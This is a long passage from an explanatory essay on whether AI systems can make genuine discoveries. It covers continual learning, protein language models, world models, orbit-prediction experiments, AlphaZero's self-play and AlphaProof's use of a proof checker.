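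Sutton's argument applies to fewer systems than it seems to, because it covers only "ordinary" generative AI, by which he means models that don't evaluate their own output as they run. He counts Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a program can check, among the systems already capable of true discovery. So he accepts that a language model with a checker can discover things. His definition excludes many language models as people now build and use them, and his remaining claim, that a system without evaluation can't evaluate, is close to a tautology.

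Wen and colleagues have some evidence that prediction can itself supply the evaluation. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, again without human labels. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by RL. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

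A model that has read millions of complaints and compliments could easily have learned what people find helpful. It's less clear that it could use what it learned to recognize a good idea in a science that doesn't exist yet, because the text may not contain the standard for judging one. The sun poems are a trivial example of a standard the model couldn't have learned from the text.

### Learning with fixed weights

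Discovery also requires keeping what works, so that later ideas can build on it. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects that a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never change while people use it. Byrnes made a more detailed argument the same year, using the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. The network estimates the total future reward $Q_w(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and reaching a new situation $s'$, it adjusts its weights $w$. In simplified form, the update is

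$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_w(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\,\big]\,\nabla_w Q_w(s,a)$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Repeating this update millions of times can turn a player that moves at random into an expert.

Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each move of a deep Q-network as it improves at the game Breakout over a million steps. Someone then freezes the transformer's weights and has it play whichever move it predicts is most likely. It might play about as well as the deep Q-network did at some stage, but Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving as the deep Q-network would. To do that, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the deep Q-network's weights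 $w$ using only its temporary internal activity.

Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that needs unlimited computing power, could imitate a deep Q-network as it learns. The method considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. One of those programs is the deep Q-network, including its update rule, so with enough data the method would find it. Training a transformer searches a much narrower space, which contains only the computations that one network can perform with different fixed weights, and ends at whichever comes closest to the deep Q-network's behaviour. Byrnes argues that letting the transformer reason for thousands of steps doesn't change this, because its weights still stay fixed.

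Byrnes applies this to the sealed country of geniuses. A language model might imitate what such a country does in a minute, but not in a century. It might also imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because its training text includes people at both stages. But it couldn't imitate the learning itself in a way that extends to someone spending years on a field nobody has written about. Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or can't reach superintelligence. A separate claim Byrnes makes is that most of their ability comes from imitation.

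One reply is that models do learn after training, from the text in their context. Byrnes accepts that they can imitate a few weight updates this way, but proposes a harder test, in which a model is given a textbook of a wholly unfamiliar science and asked to criticise and extend the field. Byrnes predicts complete failure, though this is only an opinion about how the experiment would turn out. Some researchers have trained transformers on the learning histories of RL agents, aiming to make them keep improving within their context. Byrnes read three papers on this work and was unconvinced, but experiments can settle the dispute.

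External memory doesn't add much to this reply. A model can store any number of notes in a database, but a note affects the model's next word only when it is in the context. A bigger database therefore helps only if the model can work with unfamiliar concepts in its context. In that case the database could matter a great deal, because it would let the model build on years of its own work.

The remaining reply is to change the weights, by training the model on the results it has produced. Byrnes agrees that this would be real continual learning, but points out that the program that collects the results and updates the weights would then be doing the work, so imitation would no longer be the method. There's a simple mathematical reason to agree. If $p$ is the model's own distribution over texts, then

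$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\nabla \log p(x)\big] = 0$$

Training a model on an unselected sample of its own output doesn't move its weights in any direction on average, because the model already predicts that output as well as anything could. The model improves only if the new training text is better than what it would ordinarily write. It might think for longer before writing the text, or a person or a checker might throw out the bad parts. Retraining therefore answers the argument about fixed weights, but it needs the evaluation that Sutton says is missing. Byrnes doubts that language models alone could produce useful new concepts this way and get them into their own weights.

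Sutton calls training on synthetic data, which is generated by a program, "a big mistake". Javed, his former student, says that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good, so progress depends on what they know. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that the loss could be used to select the data, and that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers keep correcting those simulations against the real world, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His argument is good for driving but weaker for mathematics, where a proof checker can select the data without experts.

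Changing the weights is also difficult in practice. A network that makes a large adjustment to fit one new example can lose much of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Javed cites Cursor, which updates its code-completion model on large batches of data from many users. That reduces the damage, but it doesn't help someone who wants to teach a model one particular thing. Sutton thinks researchers can solve the problem by giving each weight its own step size, so that most weights hardly move, and by regularly adding new units with random weights. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton and Javed have founded a start-up, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn during operation. Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.

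### Whether a predictor could have found general relativity

Even a predictor that kept learning might never reach a new theory if reducing its errors didn't lead it there. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues this from the history of general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations extremely well. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. A system trained to predict the observations would have had almost no loss left to reduce, and so no reason to replace Newton's theory with curved spacetime.

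Deduction couldn't supply the theory either, because deduction starts from axioms and Einstein needed new ones. Zahavy thinks they came from abduction, inventing an explanation for something surprising. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects released in the box would seem to fall at the same rate whatever they were made of, just as they do under gravity. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the equations from Einstein's assumptions, but couldn't have made the assumptions, because it has no physical experience to simulate. He proposes giving AI systems a world model, a simulator in which they can act and see what happens.

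One could reply that Einstein was compressing too, since his theory explains why the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which Newton's theory treats as a coincidence. Zahavy answers that this simplicity was visible only afterwards. Einstein's equations got worse along the way, and his 1913 draft had ten complicated ones with no clear geometric meaning, so a system looking for short descriptions might have added Vulcan instead.

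That worry is reasonable for a system that improves by small steps, but it doesn't show that an AI system could not have found the axioms. Experiments had confirmed the equality of the two masses to about one part in a billion, so the data contained a striking clue, even though it caused no prediction errors. Zahavy also says that Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's theory and the theory of electromagnetism, and that an AI system could plausibly find such a conflict by searching the literature. A system trained to predict physics papers would have learned from the arguments as well as the measurements, unlike one trained to predict planetary positions.

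Zahavy supports the argument with one historical example and no experiments on models. Zahavy also treats ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, as a test of abduction without the physical simulation. By that standard, a language model that solves these puzzles is already doing abduction on a small scale. We don't yet know whether text can replace the experience of falling.

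Einstein made his assumptions without any new measurement, but he needed measurements to confirm them. In November 1915 his equations accounted for Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured long before. His prediction that gravity bends starlight wasn't confirmed until Arthur Eddington measured the bending several years later.

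## Learning by predicting measurements of nature

Planetary positions, protein sequences, thermometer readings and most of what a camera records were not written by anyone, so a model that predicts them doesn't have to learn what any author believed. Learning a regularity that nobody has noticed lowers the model's loss just as learning a famous one does.

Such data still have limits. People choose what to measure, and measurements contain errors. Protein databases mostly contain proteins that worked well enough for some organism to survive, and few failures. Even weather records contain some human theory. GraphCast, a forecasting model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from records going back to 1979 and beat the leading conventional forecast on most measures. But those records came from a model that uses known physics to fill the gaps between observations. Observation alone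 also often can't show what causes what.

### How a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. The ESM models learn about proteins by predicting hidden residues in a sequence from the rest, as EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* describes. The penalty for each guess works as it does for text, so a blind guess among 20 residues has a penalty of about 4.3 bits.

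This could teach a model about shape. For example, suppose positions 30 and 80 touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. If a mutation flips the charge at position 30, the protein works only if the charge at position 80 flips too. Suppose half the related proteins have one arrangement and half the other. A model that ignores position 30 has a loss of 1 bit when it predicts the charge at position 80, while a model that uses position 30 has a loss near zero. Training therefore teaches the model which distant positions vary together, even though it is never given a shape.

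Researchers can check this by recording the model's internal activity for each residue and fitting a simple formula that uses it to predict, for example, whether two residues touch. A 2023 review, *Generative models for protein sequence modeling*, describes how Rives and colleagues used this method to test a model trained on 250 million sequences. The model's internal activity carried information about which residues touch, where the chain forms coils and strands, and which proteins are distantly related. Fitting the formula still requires some proteins with measured structures.

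AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, relies much more on such measurements. It learned to predict shapes directly from the many thousands of structures that laboratories had solved over decades. For each new protein, it also finds and aligns related sequences, which makes the paired mutations easy to detect. ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on a newer ESM model, can work from a single sequence. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 passed a test of predicting how antibodies attach to their targets in 50% of cases, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3.

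The two approaches overlap. AlphaFold 2's training also included predicting hidden residues, and a predictor like ESMFold2 needs solved structures to learn the last step, converting its internal representation into atomic coordinates. The advantage of self-supervised learning is that it can use sequences whose structures nobody has solved. According to Biohub (2026), the non-profit that now develops ESM, the newer model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences.

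### Designing proteins that evolution didn't make

A model that can fill in a few blanks in a protein chain can also fill in a chain that is nearly all blanks. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) used one such model, ESM3, to design a green fluorescent protein, a relative of the proteins that make some jellyfish and corals glow.

EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes how researchers gave the model the structure of a few residues from the core of a natural fluorescent protein and had it generate the rest. They made 96 of the designs in the laboratory, and several glowed. One of these was very different from any known fluorescent protein, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural ones and took a week to start glowing properly. ESM3 then generated 96 more designs starting from that one. The brightest, esmGFP, was about as bright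 as natural fluorescent proteins.

esmGFP shares only 58% of its 229 residues with its closest known relative. The developers call that relative a natural protein, but Live Science's *New glowing molecule invented by AI* identifies it as a human-modified version of a sea anemone protein. The 500 million years in the paper's title is an estimate of how long natural evolution would take to produce a protein this different, so it measures evolutionary distance rather than how hard the protein was to find.

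There are $20^{229}$ possible sequences of this length, so a random search would almost certainly have failed. Prediction cut the search to 192 experiments, but the researchers still needed the first 96 to learn where to start the second round. ESM3 also trained on structures and functions, including hundreds of millions of data points that other programs had predicted, so it did not learn only from measured sequences.

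More recent designs have had higher success rates and more obvious uses. In 2026 Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. Of the small designs, 36% to 88% attached, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of those based on antibodies. The successful designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so the model is unlikely to have copied known ones.

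General-purpose language models can now do some of this too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that GPT-6.2 can design new protein shapes using only reasoning and code. In OpenAI's laboratory test, a specialised tool supplied the sequences for the shapes, and 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. The same article describes a test by Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, in which Claude models predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein models did. Some scientists suspect that the language models are partly reproducing their training data. If that data includes protein databases, as seems likely, these models have learned from measurements too, which makes the distinction between predicting text and predicting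 nature less clear.

### LeCun's case for learning by observation

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks intelligent machines should learn mostly through self-supervised learning. In a 2016 talk he compared intelligence to a cake, with self-supervised learning (which he then called unsupervised) as the cake itself, learning from human labels as the icing, and RL as the cherry. He based the comparison on how much feedback each method provides. He roughly estimated that a reward provides a few bits now and then, a label provides 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting the missing parts of a video provides millions.

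He also argues from people and animals. In Financial Express' retelling, *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, a cat can cross a cluttered room without having read a word, and a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already know how objects behave. This is a good argument for learning from more than text, but a weaker one for learning by watching, because both the teenager and the cat have spent years pushing things and bumping into them.

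LeCun's later work addresses another weakness of the cake analogy, which is that most of the millions of bits in a video are useless. A model that predicts every pixel must predict how each leaf on a tree will flutter. If a car might turn either left or right, the picture with the lowest expected squared error is a blurred mixture of both.

LeCun's solution, which he introduced in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the picture itself. An encoder $f$ summarises what the system has seen, $x$, and a predictor $g$ uses this to guess the summary of what follows, $y$:

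$$L = \ell\big(g(f(x)),\; \bar f(y)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between the guess and the actual summary. The encoder can omit the leaves, since the system never has to redraw them. But it could also omit everything, because the guess would always be right if every picture had the same summary. A common safeguard is to make $\bar f$ a slowly updated copy of $f$ that the training signal doesn't adjust directly.

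LeCun founded AMI Labs to pursue this programme. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expects to start with fundamental research rather than a quick product. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July.

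One of his reasons is that language models generate one token at a time, so their errors accumulate. If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong and the model could never recover, only 37% of 100-token answers would contain no error. But a model that reasons at length can correct its mistakes. Errors also accumulate in JEPA models. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained one on small images of a simulated pendulum and had it predict 400 steps ahead from two images. Its typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians, or about 50 degrees.

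The error fell to 13 degrees when the researchers added a component that learned an energy function and used the equations of mechanics to predict the pendulum's motion. Both versions learned from the pendulum's true positions and velocities as well as the images. The experiment was small, with only 200 training episodes, but in it, predicting an abstract representation wasn't enough to make the long forecasts accurate without some physics supplied by the researchers.

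### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the early 17th century, Kepler predicted the paths of planets by fitting ellipses to them. Decades later, Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict planets' paths also learns Newton's law.

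Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it briefly to output forces, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. If the model had been using something like Newton's mechanics to predict the orbits, it should have predicted the other forces easily, but its predictions were poor.

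In a larger test, they searched for the formula that best described the model's predicted forces. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

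The test on our solar system didn't require the model to learn a planet's own mass, which hardly affects its orbit and so can't be learned from the positions. The researchers had rescaled each planet's forces so that its largest force was 1, which takes the masses out of the problem. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, in which each body visibly moves the other. This time the formula was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is still wrong.

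In the same paper, models trained on records of the board game Othello almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained them further to output the board, the models often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that such models instead learn the distinctions they need for their next prediction, which can fall well short of the full state of the world.

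Three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, also did badly on a small version of the force test. Their training text surely contains Newton's law, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers to predict as forces. So a model can be trained on text containing the law and still not recognise where it applies.

### Changing what the model finds easy to learn

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to how the original model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, but adding noise to the past positions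 during training made the predictions much more stable.

The model still didn't use Newton's approach until they limited how much of the past it could see. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{\|\mathbf r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one is the pull of gravity. A model that sees only two positions has to work out that pull. A model that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse.

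The models seem to have done this. With two positions, a simple formula recovered the force from the model's internal activity almost exactly ($R^2$ of about 0.999), but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With a hundred positions, it recovered the shape more accurately than the force.

Long contexts also gave more accurate predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose the best predictor would therefore have chosen Kepler's method over Newton's. This is a serious problem for the hope that better prediction alone will lead to deeper laws, and it agrees with Zahavy's point that Newton's theory left almost no prediction error for Einstein to remove.

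The experiment also relied on people who knew the answer. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics needs two. They also gave every simulated sun the same mass; if the masses varied, two positions wouldn't be enough to predict the third. It's much less clear which restriction a researcher should choose in a field whose laws nobody knows.

### When a video model obeys a law

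Results with video look more encouraging. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that realistic video can still break the laws of physics, such as when objects vanish or momentum changes for no reason. To look for subtler physical behaviour, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, further trained six video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during earthquakes. The training loss had no physics terms.

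All six models learned that a lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm. Five also learned that a pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. For a swing of maximum angle $\theta_0$ (in radians), the period is

$$T \approx T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

where $T_n$ is the period of a very small swing. The full formula makes the period 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, so a model could have ignored it at almost no cost. The best model also adjusted correctly in 60 of 63 cases when the researchers changed the shaking halfway through, which makes it unlikely that it was replaying training videos.

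This counts against the strongest version of LeCun's argument. The generators compress video before predicting it, but they must still be able to reconstruct the picture, and most of them learned a fairly subtle regularity anyway. However, what they learned was patchy. Given a single frame of a lamp released from 60 degrees, only one model usually made it swing correctly. Another left the lamp hanging in mid-air, but made it swing correctly when given two seconds of earlier motion.

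Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the model's output obeys it in new cases. By that standard, Vafa and colleagues' transformer might well have learned gravity, since it predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen. Vafa and colleagues wanted the model to use the same law for a different task. Their test seems better for judging whether a model has found something like Newton's law, but Li and colleagues' test is enough if people only want good forecasts.

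### Getting readable knowledge out

Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that matches a model's output. This method can work when the model has the right structure. In 2023 Lemos and colleagues used it to recover Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, but they had built his laws of motion into the network.

Another approach is to compare a model's internal activity with quantities that people already understand. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), researchers trained a model on simulated orbits and compared the frequencies in its representations with the sizes of the orbits. The frequency varied with orbit size $a$ as $a^{-1.4991}$, which matches the $a^{-3/2}$ of Kepler's third law almost exactly. But any good predictor of a repeating motion has to track the motion's period, and the researchers already knew which two quantities to compare.

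Sparse autoencoders depend less on knowing what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the internal activity $h$ of the first as a sum of a few features from a long list:

$$h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

Each $d_k$ is a pattern of activity, and $a_k$ is how strongly it is present. Because only a few features are active at once, people can often work out what each one means by looking at the proteins that activate it. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) applies the method to an ESM model to try to find new biology by studying the model.

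Biohub's researchers extracted about 16,000 features from their newer model and had an automated system describe them using protein databases. This method can only identify biology that people already know. The features that match nothing in the databases are more interesting, but each might be a discovery or a quirk of the model, and it will usually take an experiment to tell. Biohub reports that its map of proteins shows evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes that existing databases had missed. Gujral, a researcher quoted in MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, still describes learning new biology from inside the models as something for the future, when they are much more powerful.

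An accurate model is more like a skill than a theory until someone extracts a concept from it, but it can still produce facts. Researchers can make esmGFP and see it glow without understanding how ESM3 generated the sequence. Such facts may be enough for designing a drug, provided that a laboratory tests each design.

People can use a readable law to work out where else it should apply and what evidence would count against it. Without one, they mostly have to test a model to find out where it fails. Liu and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that only a model that has found the underlying mechanism can handle cases very different from its training data.

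Sometimes there may be no short law to extract. For example, physicists have the equations for a protein's shape but can't solve them fast enough, so a large, unreadable model may be about as good an answer as people can get.

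## Reinforcement learning in games and formal proof

The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but working it out directly takes too much computing power, as it does for a protein's shape. Protein models can learn from measurements instead. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero had no measurements or human games to learn from, so it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself.

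AlphaZero can learn from its own games because it searches ahead before each move. A model that trains on an unselected sample of its own output learns nothing on average, but the moves AlphaZero trains on are usually better than the ones it would have chosen without searching. It also trains on the result of each game, which the rules determine.

### How AlphaZero improves on its own moves

AlphaZero has a neural network with weights $\theta$, which takes a position $s$ and gives two outputs:

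$$(\mathbf p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf p$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and $v$ is a guess at the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then improves on $\mathbf p$. It builds up a tree of possible continuations, following one line of play at a time. At each position in the tree, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

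$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value the search has found so far after move $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave that move. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, the sum is the total number of tries for all moves from $s$, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The search therefore tends to choose moves that have turned out well, but it gives a bonus to moves that have a high probability from the network or few tries so far.

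Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has tried 100 lines from some position. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and 80 tries of A have an average value of 0.50. It gave move B a probability of 0.1, and 4 tries of B have an average value of 0.45. A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.57, and B scores 0.45 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.65. The search tries B next, even though B has a lower average. If B's average stays at 0.45, the search tries B four times before returning to A.

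When a line reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it, and the search includes this value in the average for each move that led there. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero did this 800 times before each training move. The paper suggests that averaging the evaluations tends to cancel out the network's errors, whereas a traditional chess program can base its choice on one bad evaluation.

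The search ends with new probabilities $\boldsymbol\pi$, which depend on how often it tried each move:

$$\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sharpens or flattens these probabilities, as it does for a language model. AlphaZero uses them to choose moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss

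$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^\top \log \mathbf p + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

The squared difference $(z-v)^2$ penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gives a position a value of 0.6 and the player loses, the penalty is 2.56. The term $-\boldsymbol\pi^\top \log \mathbf p$ is lowest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but the search spends 600 of its 800 tries on it, then at a temperature of 1, training pushes that probability towards 75%. The remaining term keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

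The network thus learns to approximate the search's results without searching, and the next search starts from these better estimates. The game's result matters because the search relies on the network's own evaluations, which could be consistently wrong. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, since otherwise it might never try a good move to which the network gave a low probability.

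People gave AlphaZero the exact rules of the game but no strategy. It used the rules to simulate moves and to score finished games. For chess, it played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. A single chip would have needed about five years.

The final version of the AlphaZero work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaZero was the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

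### How much the human games had mattered

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used nearly the same loop for Go alone. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design that they trained to predict human experts' moves. The network trained on human moves played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

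This is a fair test of imitation, but not of human games as a starting point for RL, because the second network only imitated. AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had used both human games and RL. AlphaGo Zero beat it 100 games to 0 after three days of training. That score is weaker evidence about human data than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

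The closest comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used hand-designed features of the position. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. The match shows that a program could surpass Master's level without human examples. It doesn't prove that such examples do lasting harm, because the hand-designed features, rather than the human games, could have held Master back.

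AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred previously unknown variations. It learned about ladders, simple captures that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's skill depended on search. Its rating was 5,185 with search, but the network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the program that beat the European champion in 2015. Researchers who want to extract knowledge from such a system therefore have to study its search as well as its network.

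### What the grandmasters learned

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Researchers had to filter these out to find concepts that were new to humans.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the grandmaster study, compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. The researchers looked for concepts in the form of simple patterns of internal activity that were stronger at every step of the preferred lines. For each concept, they then looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it and tested whether that version could learn it from examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.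 They also dropped concepts they could describe about as well using patterns from human games.

One of the surviving concepts involves a bishop. The grandmaster who saw the position moved the bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then moved it back to the same square. The pawn move slightly weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

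Each of the four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried positions from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new positions. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

These results are encouraging, but no grandmaster practised on ordinary AlphaZero positions for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with such experienced players. They also acknowledge that it is hard to say exactly what the examples of a concept have in common, so the grandmasters seem to have learned a skill that nobody can yet describe.

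### Practising with a proof checker

A proof checker gives mathematics something like the rules of a game. Lean, the proof checker that Google DeepMind used, is also a programming language in which people can write proofs as code. After each step, Lean computes what remains to be proved, and it accepts the proof only when nothing remains. It therefore supplies the equivalent of a game's next position and final result. It can't check whether a theorem is interesting, or whether the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended.

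Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built AlphaProof, which searches for Lean proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs, which mathematicians had written over many years, and then generated about a hundred million more. Lean checked its attempts, so the system could learn from proofs that no person had written or read.

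A system that learns by proving statements needs a supply of them, whereas a chess system can start every game from the same position. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that a language model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof. Many such translations are likely to be wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still useful for practice because it is an exact statement. AlphaProof thus depended on people much more than AlphaZero did, for its problems as well as its first proofs.

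Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* describes how AlphaProof, when it couldn't solve a problem, could generate many variants of it and train on those before trying again. For an inequality about any number of variables, for example, a useful variant might have only two. This is a narrow form of the continual learning that Sutton and Byrnes say language models lack. The weights change while the system works on the problem, and Lean checks its proofs so that it doesn't learn from its own mistaken ones.

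AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) equated their combined score with a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total. The problems already had solutions, so the systems demonstrated a skill without producing new mathematics.

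Later systems have surpassed it. In 2025, general-purpose language models reached gold-medal level with proofs written in ordinary language, and in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

### The argument for an era of experience

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton divide recent AI into an era of simulation, when RL systems mastered games, and an era of human data, when language models learned from people. Language models were far more general than the game-playing systems, but in Silver and Sutton's view they lost those systems' ability to discover their own knowledge. They expect an era of experience to combine generality with discovery, with agents that learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

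One reason they give is that AI developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that existing human data can't capture new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond current human understanding.

The last claim is right about facts that depend on new measurements, but it is too strong in general. Published articles already implied the link Swanson proposed between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, and a system that lacks a proof needs more computation, not more data.

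Their other reason concerns rewards. Developers often train language models on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. For instance, an expert might read a cake recipe and score it. A grounded reward comes from the consequences, as when someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted. So people can supply grounded rewards too, if they judge the results of an action.

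Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement imposes an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that its judges underrate. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, for example, surprised both Lee and the commentators. Professionals scoring each move as AlphaGo played it might well have marked this one down, but the result of the game didn't depend on their opinion.

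The ceiling is set by what the judges can recognise, which is higher than what they can do themselves. People can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced, such as a proof they can follow but would never have found. The ceiling rises if the judges have a checker or time to investigate.

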